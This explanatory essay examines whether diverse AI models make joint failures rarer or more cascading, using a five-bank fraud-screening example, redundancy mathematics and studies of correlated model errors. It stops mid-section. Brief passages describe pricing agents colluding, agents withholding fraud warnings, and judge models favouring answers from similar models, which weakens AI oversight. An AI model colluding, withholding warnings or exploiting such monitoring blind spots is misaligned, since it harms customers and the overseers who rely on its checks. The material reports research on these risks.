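# Does a diverse ecosystem of AI models make failures rarer or more cascading?

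## Three ways in which AI systems fail together

An ecosystem of AI models consists of the models in use at one time, the products that companies build on them, and the links through which those products affect one another. The products are built on a fairly small number of base models, also called foundation models. A base model is a large model that learns from a broad mass of text, images and other data, so that companies can adapt it to many purposes, such as chatbots or programs that score loan applications. The companies and groups that train and supply these models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, are called providers. Thousands of products can use the same base model, and a product may use several.

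Many newer products are agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools, for instance to search a database or send a payment order. Agents may also exchange messages with other agents. They add links to the ecosystem that did not exist when people typed questions into separate chatbots. A link through which one system's output or state changes another's is called a coupling. Examples include a message between two agents and a market price that one trading program moves and another reacts to.

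Whether model diversity (how much the models in use differ in behaviour) makes joint failure rarer depends first on how the failure comes about. If institutions all rely on one model, its mistakes affect all of them, which is a reason to want variety. But when models that behave differently act on each other's outputs, the interaction may cause failures of its own.

### Five banks that screen payments

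Suppose five banks use AI to screen outgoing payments. Each bank's model checks the amount, the payee, the customer's history and outside records, then either clears the payment or holds it for a human to review. It also shares its verdict on the payee with the other four banks. Banks do use AI in roughly this way. Weistroffer (2026) studied the use of AI in finance for the European Central Bank in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for fraud detection, credit scoring and portfolio management, and that the technology can expose them to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

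The banks can fail together because their models share a flaw. For example, if every model treats a payment as safe when the reference line looks like a hospital invoice, a fraudster who discovers this can rob customers of all five banks in an afternoon. Variety directly reduces this kind of failure, because if two of the banks switch to models without the flaw, they stop the fraud. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers using the same model. The term also has to cover separately trained models that behave alike, since five of them with the same blind spot would leave the banks no better off. A monoculture leads to correlated failure, which means that several systems fail on the same case more often than they would if their failures were independent.

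Models can also fail together because they all receive the same bad input. For example, a shell company that a criminal set up last month might appear in the official company register as a manufacturer with twenty years of trading. All five models would consult the register and clear the payment, even if each worked exactly as its designers intended. Because the banks all rely on the same record, replacing the models would help only if one of the replacements happened to check the register against another source.

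Proving where the data came from doesn't help either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about oracles, the components that fetch outside data for a program and guarantee its origin. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

The third way is a cascade, in which a failure or error in one system causes failures or errors in others. For example, bank A's model wrongly marks an honest exporter as a fraud risk and shares that verdict. Bank B's model uses the verdict as evidence and freezes the exporter's account. Two banks now appear to agree, so bank C's model freezes the account too. A cascade requires the systems to be coupled, but it doesn't require a flaw common to all the models or a false record at the start.

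Differences between models can stop an error from spreading or create a new one. Bank B's model may differ from bank A's in a way that lets it detect that the exporter's history is clean and leave the account open. The false alarm then stops at the second bank, whereas five copies of one model that all made the same mistake would have passed it on to every bank. But suppose bank A's model uses the label "high risk" for anything that deserves a second look, while bank B's model learned from data in which the label meant proven fraud. Bank B's model would then treat a mere suspicion as proven fraud, an error that two copies of the same model would have avoided because they would have interpreted the label the same way.

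Real incidents can mix these routes. An investigator can separate them by asking whether a different model, a corrected record or a cut link would have prevented the damage. An outage at a cloud company that hosts several providers belongs with the bad inputs here, because it can stop very different models at the same moment.

### How often, and how many at once

"Rarer" is ambiguous when a failure can involve several institutions. Suppose each new fraud pattern has a one-in-ten chance of getting past any given model. If all five banks use the same model, one pattern in ten gets past all five banks and the rest get past none. If the banks use five models whose failures are independent, the chance that a pattern gets past at least one bank is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the chance that it gets past all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In both cases, an average of 0.5 banks fail per pattern.

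In this example, variety makes it four times as likely that at least one bank fails, but almost eliminates the chance that all of them fail at once. Whether that is a good trade depends on how losses add up. If each bank bears only its own losses, the average loss is the same with or without variety. But if the banks repay victims from a common fund, or if customers of a failed bank need another bank to turn to, five failures on one day do far more harm than five spread over a year. In that case variety is worth having, even though it means more days on which some bank fails.

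Coupling changes this comparison. Suppose that when a fraudulent payee gets past one bank, the other four banks' models take that bank's clean verdict into account. With five independent models, 41 of every hundred patterns get past at least one bank. If about one in four of those then gets past the other banks too, total failures are as frequent as with a single shared model. If more do, the varied system has more total failures as well as more patterns that get past at least one bank. This calculation understates the benefit of variety because it ignores the chance that a different model at the next bank might reject the bad verdict. Experiments would have to measure how often that happens. Still, the calculation shows how a system of independent models can lose its advantage without any of the models getting worse.

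### Pluralism as insurance, interaction as a hazard

There are two opposing views of this problem. One is that using different models protects against shared failure. Kim and colleagues describe this expectation before testing it. They write that if firms use different models, fewer people should be rejected by every firm, and that combining several models should avoid correlated failure. In the case of the banks, an exporter wrongly refused by one bank's model could go to another bank. Disagreement between models would also be useful, because when four models clear a payment and a fifth holds it, a human has a reason to look.

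*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, traces the appeal of redundancy to ordinary practices such as sending three engineers to check a bridge. It warns that redundancy can fail when AI reviewers share a training heritage, because they can also share gaps, and a human supervisor may then mistake a collective error for confirmation. This objection does not undermine the insurance argument for models that really do differ.

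The other expectation is that interaction among many AI systems is itself a source of instability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the fullest statement of this view. Hammond and colleagues object that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with each other in use. A system that behaves well by itself can still contribute to serious harm in a network, and a small change in one part of a network can change how the whole network behaves.

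They sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal, as when the two banks' models are both meant to stop fraud but fail because of a misunderstanding about what a label means. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. For example, banks' agents might each withhold fraud warnings to gain a commercial edge, so that all the banks lose more to fraud. Collusion is cooperation where the public wants competition, as when pricing agents at rival banks settle on the same high fee.

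Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these three failure modes: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that appear only at the group level) and multi-agent security. Network effects and destabilising dynamics matter most for the banks. Network effects include errors that grow as they pass from system to system, changes in which systems are connected, and homogeneity (many agents relying on a few similar base models). Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops, in which a system's output returns as its input and amplifies the original movement.

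The report's best evidence that differences between models cause failure is a small driving experiment. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, and trained one on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (pull to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull to the left). A separate vision model described road scenes to both. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 after it, though either convention works if everyone follows it. The experiment didn't include a pair trained on the same country's rules, which would have shown how much of the rise came from the clash and how much from the training. The cars also had no chance to agree on a side beforehand, and Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to prevent many failures of this type.

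In the best-known historical case of failure through interaction, variety is less clearly to blame. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated trading programs reacted to one another. Later studies concluded that high-frequency programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues observe that instability in such cases can come from synchronisation, when programs with similar strategies respond to the same signals and all sell together. Such a failure results from the programs' similarity as well as their interaction.

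The report is not a case for monoculture. Its remedies for correlated failure include diversifying agents and their underlying models, and monitoring for correlated behaviour. Hammond and colleagues also say that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as increased robustness, so the report cannot show that interaction does more harm than good. The remaining dispute is whether, when different systems are coupled, their differences stop more errors than they create.

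### How concentrated the market is

The five banks can only buy the variety that providers offer. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many providers, publishes detailed data on current use. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, DeepSeek's models took 26.5% of text requests. The second-largest provider, probably Google, had 20.1%, followed by OpenAI with 18.5%, the Chinese company Z.ai with 10.7% and Anthropic with 5.5%. The top three handled about 65% of the requests. The sum of the squared shares, a standard index of concentration, is roughly 0.16, about the same as for six providers of equal size.

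That is neither a monopoly nor a crowd. But OpenRouter counts only its own traffic, and a bank that buys directly from a provider does not appear in it. Other measures give quite different pictures:

- **Money:** EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) dates that lead to 30 November. Until then Anthropic's models had drawn more spending than Google's, on what looks like a much smaller number of requests.
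- **Volume of text:** Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) counts six Chinese models among the nine most used in the week to 22 November. Those six together handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that passed through OpenRouter that week.
- **Consumer chatbots:** ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six services in September, by an estimate in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Yet Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, had reported a far lower share in June.
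- **Large companies:** OpenAI took about 56% of spending on models in a survey that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published as a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, and 44% of the companies used Anthropic's models in production. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* adds that companies often run the two side by side.

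The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) asked British financial firms to name their outside suppliers. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 44% of all reported model providers, 33% of data providers and 73% of cloud providers. The market for models has changed a great deal since 2024, but the differences between these figures are still useful because firms that use different models may share a cloud or data provider.

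Even a perfect table of market shares would be a poor measure of model diversity. It shows who sells the models, but the banks need to know whether the models go wrong on the same payments. Two screening products with different names may run on one base model. Models from rival providers can also make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found on a large scale. Market shares can understate diversity too, since one provider may sell several models that behave quite differently. Five banks that sign with five providers could have five independent checks on a fraudster or little more than one, and nobody can tell which from the contracts.

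## How redundancy works and how correlation limits it

A bank can guard against faults in its model by running several models on every payment and holding the payment if any of them flags it. A fraud then gets through only if every model misses it. If the misses are independent, their probabilities multiply, as they did for the five banks. The probability that n models all miss a fraud is then pⁿ, where p is the probability that each one misses it. With p = 0.05, two models both miss one fraud in 400, and five all miss about one in 3.2 million.

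Redundancy owes its appeal to that exponent, and the exponent depends on independence. Let r be the correlation between two models' failures, where 0 means independence and 1 means that the two always fail on the same cases. Both models then fail with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the rate of joint failure expected by chance. The second is the excess over chance, and r is that excess as a fraction of its largest possible value. For p = 0.05, both models miss 0.25% of frauds at r = 0, nearly three times as many at r = 0.1 (0.7%), and ten times as many at r = 0.5 (about 2.6%). At r = 0.5, the second model catches a little under half of the frauds the first one misses, while an independent model would catch 95%.

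### Why adding models stops helping

Banks can also average. Each model estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, and the bank acts on the mean. Suppose each estimate has an error with variance s² (a measure of its typical squared size), and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the sum of N errors has N terms of s², one for each model, and N(N − 1) terms of r·s², one for each ordered pair. Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N²:

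[N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = s²[(1 − r)/N + r].

As N grows, the term containing N shrinks towards zero and r·s² remains, because averaging removes the errors specific to each model but not the ones they share. Similarly, an investor who keeps buying shares that rise and fall together can't reduce risk below the part those shares have in common.

The effective number of models is the number of fully independent models that would give the same variance. Setting s² divided by this number equal to the expression above gives N/(1 + (N − 1)r). At r = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case, however many models are added. At r = 0.1, five models are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. A bank with five models at r = 0.5 would therefore gain far more by lowering the correlation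 to 0.1 than by buying another 95 models like the ones it has.

Majority votes also have a minimum error rate, however many models vote. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives it for a standard statistical model in which each verdict depends on a hidden score, partly shared by all the AI models and partly specific to each. With enough voters, the specific parts cancel out, and the vote is wrong whenever the shared part is bad enough by itself. If each AI model errs 5% of the time and half the variance of the scores is shared, even a vote among a very large number of them errs about 1% of the time.

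### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers argued about this long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority's output. By the 1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs diverged. Some advocates thought voting would allow each program to be less reliable, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. The approach relied on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

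*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million further tests and compared each program's 241 output values per test with those of an older, heavily tested program. A program failed a test if any value was wrong.

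Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 127 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from one university failed on the same tests as programs from the other, so a quirk of one university's teaching can't explain the shared failures.

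About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, because the specification was clear on both points.

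The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other software. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

Redundancy still helped in this experiment. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), notes that trios of the 27 programs, deciding by vote, were on average ten times as reliable as a single program. Some trios were less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee that a particular trio will be the safer choice.

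*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is a threefold reduction, compared with tenfold for the students' programs, but the two sets of programs differ too much for the comparison to be strong evidence.

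Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. Some of these trios succeeded because two of their programs were flawless and could outvote the third. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the same bugs appeared across different agents and programming languages. However, many of the 23 models were related models from one provider, so we can't tell from this experiment how well 48 unrelated models would have done.

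### Why separate work produces shared failures

Programmers who never communicate can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had turned this idea into a model the year before Knight and Leveson's paper appeared. Imagine the whole population of programs that people might write for a task. For each input, let q be the share of that population that fails on it. Two programs drawn at random both fail on that input with probability q², since the draws are independent. Over all inputs, the chance of joint failure is the average of q², and by the definition of variance this equals

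E[q]² + Var(q),

where E[q] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a typical program, and Var(q) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that no model ever fails on nine payments in ten, and that each model has a 50% chance of failing on the tenth. Each model then fails on 5% of payments overall. Two models both fail on 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of payments, ten times the 0.25% expected if failures were independent. Five models all fail on one payment in 320, compared with one in 3.2 million in the earlier calculation. The two formulas for joint failure imply that Var(q) = r·p(1 − p), so the correlation here is 0.47. This correlation arises entirely because some payments are harder than others, since the models fail independently on any given hard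 payment.

A low failure rate is therefore not evidence that programs fail independently. Programs that rarely fail, but always on the same inputs, are less independent than programs that fail often but are equally likely to fail on any input. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they made up a distribution they considered plausible. In their example, a single program fails once in 5,000 runs. A vote among five programs makes failure about 100 times rarer, but it would make failure more than 100,000 times rarer if the programs failed independently.

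They also showed that adding programs to the vote can raise the failure rate. If more than half the population fails on some input, adding programs makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. In one of their examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises when more are added. Voting always helps on average if no input makes more than half the population fail.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them come from different ones, for example because one team has to use a different programming language or a different way of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, q₁ and q₂, and a program from each fails on the same input with probability

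E[q₁]·E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs, and negative if each does well where the other does badly. If it is negative, the two fail together less often than independent methods would. In the payments example, if the second model has a 50% chance of failing on a different tenth of the payments from the first, each model still fails 5% of the time, but they never fail together.

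This is the theoretical case for buying models from different providers, which is a way of choosing different methods. Mixing methods can help even if the covariance isn't negative. Since (q₁ − q₂)² can't be negative, a pair that uses both methods fails together no more often than the average of the two pairs that each use only one. But it can fail together more often than the better single-method pair if one method is much less reliable than the other.

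There is little evidence that real methods achieve a negative covariance. In their review, Littlewood and colleagues mention two estimates. The one from Knight and Leveson's programs was positive. The other was negative, but it came from an experiment they call contrived, in which the researchers had planted the errors. Littlewood and colleagues advise against assuming any level of dependence between two programs without measuring it.

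### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Dependence can be measured by computing r for every pair of models, but with three or more models these values don't determine the co-failure rate, which is the share of cases on which every model fails. Chen proves this with an example in which three models, A, B and C, are each wrong half the time and every pair is independent, so any two are both wrong on exactly a quarter of cases.

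If all three are independent, like three coin tosses, they all fail on 1/8 of cases. To get the other two results, divide the cases into four equal groups and choose which models fail in each:

| Group of cases | Models that fail if the co-failure rate is 0 | Models that fail if it is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | none | A, B and C |
| Second quarter | A and B | A |
| Third quarter | A and C | B |
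| Fourth quarter | B and C | C |

In both columns, each model fails in two of the four groups, and each pair fails together in exactly one. Every pair therefore has r = 0, and checking the models two at a time would not distinguish the columns. But in one column all three models never fail together, while in the other they do so twice as often as independent models would.

The better column depends on how the bank uses the models. If it holds a payment whenever any model flags it, the first column is perfect, since some model is always right. If it takes a majority vote, the second column is better, because the majority is wrong in only one group out of four, compared with three out of four in the first. Three copies of a single model would be wrong only half the time, so the variety in the first column makes the majority vote worse. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this can happen.

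One identity covers all these cases, and Kim (2026) uses it in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* to analyse votes among language models. With three models, if D is the average rate at which a pair fails together and F is the rate at which all three fail, the majority is wrong at a rate of 3D − 2F. For a given D, a higher F therefore makes a majority vote more reliable but makes a system that needs only one correct model less reliable.

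### A ceiling measured on 67 models

Chen's main experiment directly measured the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, on 67 models from 21 providers available in June 2026. This rate limits how accurate a combination of models can be. A router sends each question to the model that seems most likely to answer it well. A vote picks the most common answer. Other schemes try a cheap model first and use a stronger one when the first has low confidence. All of these methods return an answer that one of the models gave, so they are wrong whenever every model is wrong. Their accuracy therefore can't exceed one minus the co-failure rate.

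On MATH-500, a set of competition problems that require a worked-out answer, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 questions, a co-failure rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model scored 83.6%, so a selector that always picked the best model for each question could have added at most 11.2 percentage points.

Chen also used the correlations between pairs of models to calculate how often all 67 should fail together. A standard statistical model predicted 2.1%, less than half the true rate. The prediction was exact for two models, but the gap widened as the pool grew. The likely cause is a small group of questions that every model gets wrong, an extreme case of the uneven difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If these questions make up a share c of the total, and n models fail independently on the rest with probability a, the co-failure rate is c + (1 − c)aⁿ.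 Adding models shrinks the second term, but the rate can't fall below c.

A wrong answer key or an overly strict grader would produce the same pattern by marking every model wrong. In a test on programming problems, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems with a known correct solution that passed the grader. All 18 models still failed the same 5 of 63 problems. The MATH-500 figure depends on the pool of models, which left out the variants built for long reasoning and included many small, cheap models. Stronger models have come out since June, and the ceiling would rise if even one of them solved some of the 17 questions.

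The result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, seems to show the opposite. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions, at least one of the 52 models for which Chen had complete answers was right. With so few questions, the true rate at which all the models fail together could still be as high as 3%, but the ceiling on their combined accuracy is close to 100%.

Much of that headroom may be luck, since 52 models picking at random from four options would all miss the right one only about once in three million tries. Chen removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, and all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. Some of the rise could come from the smaller pool, since 18 random guesses all miss about once in 180 tries. A panel of five language models graded the answers by majority vote. The count would have been 3 questions if one favourable judge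 were enough, or 19 if all five had to accept an answer. The written version is the better guide for a bank, because a lucky guess among 52 models helps only if the bank can tell which answer is right.

The potential gain from routing questions between models is hard to achieve even when it is large. On a mixture of easier tests, a router that always picked the best model for each question would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points. The routers that Chen trained achieved almost none of this gain, and a language model asked to do the routing picked the same model every time.

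Votes did little better. Kim tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three tests. In every trio, another member correctly answered some question that the strongest member got wrong. But the vote beat the strongest member in only 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro (broad academic questions), 4.68% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 0.61% on MuSiQue (questions that require combining facts from several documents). Two weaker models often outvoted a strong one that was right.

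Variety helps when the models are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the best one. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers, and the different models scored 2.7 points higher on average. The gain was positive in all 60 data splits Chen tried, but on MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

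The ceiling does not apply when another model reads the candidates and writes a new answer, since that answer may not be among the candidates. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, tested such a system on 200 questions that require several facts. The final model scored 46.5% alone and 62.0% after reading answers from three strong models. It scored 58.7% when it read one of those answers repeated three times, and 55.3% when it read one answer once. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any strong answer to read, and the variety of the three added between three and seven points. When the three answers came from weaker models, the final model scored 41.5%, lower than it scored alone.

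## How often separately built models make the same mistakes

A bank that adds a fraud model from a second provider hopes the two models will misjudge different payments. In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested whether different models make different mistakes, using more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards that record models' answers to thousands of exam questions. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard provided 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, provided 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The researchers also had 20 models score how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and scored a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand for comparison.

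### Picking the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong option. The average pair matched on 60% of these questions on HELM and 42.3% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with a third and 12.7% if models chose at random among the wrong options. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

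Some pairs of models made nearly all the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM questions, and they picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. A bank that bought both would have gained almost no variety. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Models that err independently can still match more often than the random rate of one third, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and some attract more mistakes than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all mistakes and the other two attract 15% each. Two independent models will then match on 0.7² + 2 × 0.15², or about 54%, of the questions they both miss. HELM's 60% is much closer to that than to a third. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth, which would make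 accurate models more likely to choose them.

Their measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026) separate the two quantities in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Among the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, the share on which both give the same wrong answer is J × E, where J is the share on which both are wrong and E is the share of those on which their wrong answers match. Kim and colleagues measured E. E matters a great deal in a vote with many possible answers, because mistakes that differ from one another don't add up to a majority. But the bank's fraud models can only clear a payment or hold it, so when two of them are both wrong, their answers always match. E is therefore 1, and the share of matching mistakes depends only on J.

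Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the matching rate varies with each characteristic of a pair when the others stay fixed. On HELM, pairs from the same provider matched 2.2 percentage points more often, and pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.6 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared provider added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5. For the CVs, the researchers subtracted the human score from each model's score and correlated the differences for each pair of models. The average correlation was about 0.65, and the effect of a shared provider was too small to distinguish from chance.

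### Correcting for accuracy

A second study from 2025 found the same link between accuracy and overlap with a different measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions, including those that models got right, and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions. Two that are each 50% accurate are both right on only 25%. The measure is

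κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random, using the probabilities it assigns to the options. A model that gives option A a 51% chance and one that gives it 49% therefore count as nearly identical, even though their top answers differ. For questions with k options, chance agreement is

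a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, which are roughly their accuracies. The first term covers cases where both are right. The second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

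For example, suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option questions. If each is 90% accurate, chance agreement is about 81% and κ is 0.46. If each is only 60% accurate, chance agreement is about 41% and κ rises to 0.83, because chance explains less of the agreement between less accurate models.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity between models (κ) rose with accuracy on both tests. They checked whether difficult questions might explain the trend, but models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

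Shared mistakes also make models worse at checking each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers corrected for those models' actual accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

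### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Neither study accounted for question difficulty in its baseline, although Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 that uneven difficulty is enough to make independent programs fail together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards with difficulty included in the baseline. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

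They used item response theory, a method from psychological testing that separates the ability of the person who takes a test from the difficulty of its questions. Each AI model j has an ability θⱼ. Each question i has a number dᵢ, which is higher for easier questions, and a number aᵢ, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

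Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. The next step is to subtract the predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This leaves a residual for each model on each question. The correlation between two models' residuals is their residual correlation, and a value well above zero means that they agree more than ability and difficulty can account for. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so their baseline could also allow for tempting wrong options.

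When the baseline treated all items as equally hard, the residual correlations were strongly positive, in line with the two earlier studies. Once difficulty could vary, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

In the earlier payments example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, two AI models failed together ten times as often as their overall failure rates would predict, only because one payment in ten was hard. A baseline that includes the difficulty of each payment predicts exactly that many joint failures, so the residual correlation is zero, although changing the baseline has not made the bank any safer.

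A second experiment by Jo and colleagues suggests the opposite. They repeated the analysis with only OpenAI's models from HELM, which probably share much of their design and training data. The residual correlations among these models looked like noise. As they added models from other providers, the OpenAI models began to look alike.

This happens because the method has to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If the population is five copies of one model, all five are right on the same questions and wrong on the rest, so the method rates the first group very easy and the second very hard. Those ratings fully explain the copies' agreement, leaving no residual correlation. If different models are then added and can answer half of the supposedly hard questions, the method can no longer rate those questions as impossible, and the copies' shared mistakes on them show up as residual correlation.

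Jo and colleagues confirmed this with 57 simpler models they had trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which all combine decision trees and so tend to behave alike. The forests seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity appeared only when the analysis included other types of model. A theorem in the paper shows more generally that the less the models and questions vary, the less firmly the data determine the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties.

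They also prove that a rich enough baseline can explain away any agreement between models. With m models, there are 2ᵐ possible patterns of right and wrong answers to a question, or 32 for five models. If the questions are sorted into types by the pattern they produced, each model is either always right or always wrong within a type, so no correlation remains there. A baseline with 32 types of question therefore fits any set of results from five models, even if the models are identical. Less extreme baselines have a similar effect. As Jo and colleagues gave each model more separate abilities, the residual correlations on both leaderboards drifted towards zero.

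An analyst therefore has to decide in advance what the baseline may explain. If every model on the market clears a fraudulent payment that looks like a hospital invoice, the fraud might be hard to detect or the models might share a blind spot, and the analyst can't tell which from their answers alone. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline from a theory of how models behave, trying several reasonable ones, and investigating any differences in the results.

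Jo and colleagues analyzed the two leaderboards by allowing each model two abilities instead of one. The HELM models still fell along a single line that tracked overall accuracy. They may err independently once difficulty is accounted for, or they may be too similar for the data to reveal what they share. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which matched developer and model family but not strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models.

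A bank can use both the raw rate of joint failure and the residual correlation, but for different decisions. It needs the raw rate to judge how safe its models are as a group, because a missed fraud loses money whether the fraud was hard to detect or the models share a flaw. Residual correlation helps it choose suppliers. If the correlation is near zero for every pair of models on a varied market, the bank's two models fail together about as often as any other pair of the same ability, and replacing one with an equally able rival would help little. But if the bank's two models have a high residual correlation, and one of them has a low correlation with a third model, replacing the other with the third should help.

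### Hard for models or hard for people

One way to avoid this circularity is to measure difficulty without using the models under test. Kohli (2026) did this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli took their majority label as the right answer and used how much they disagreed to measure difficulty.

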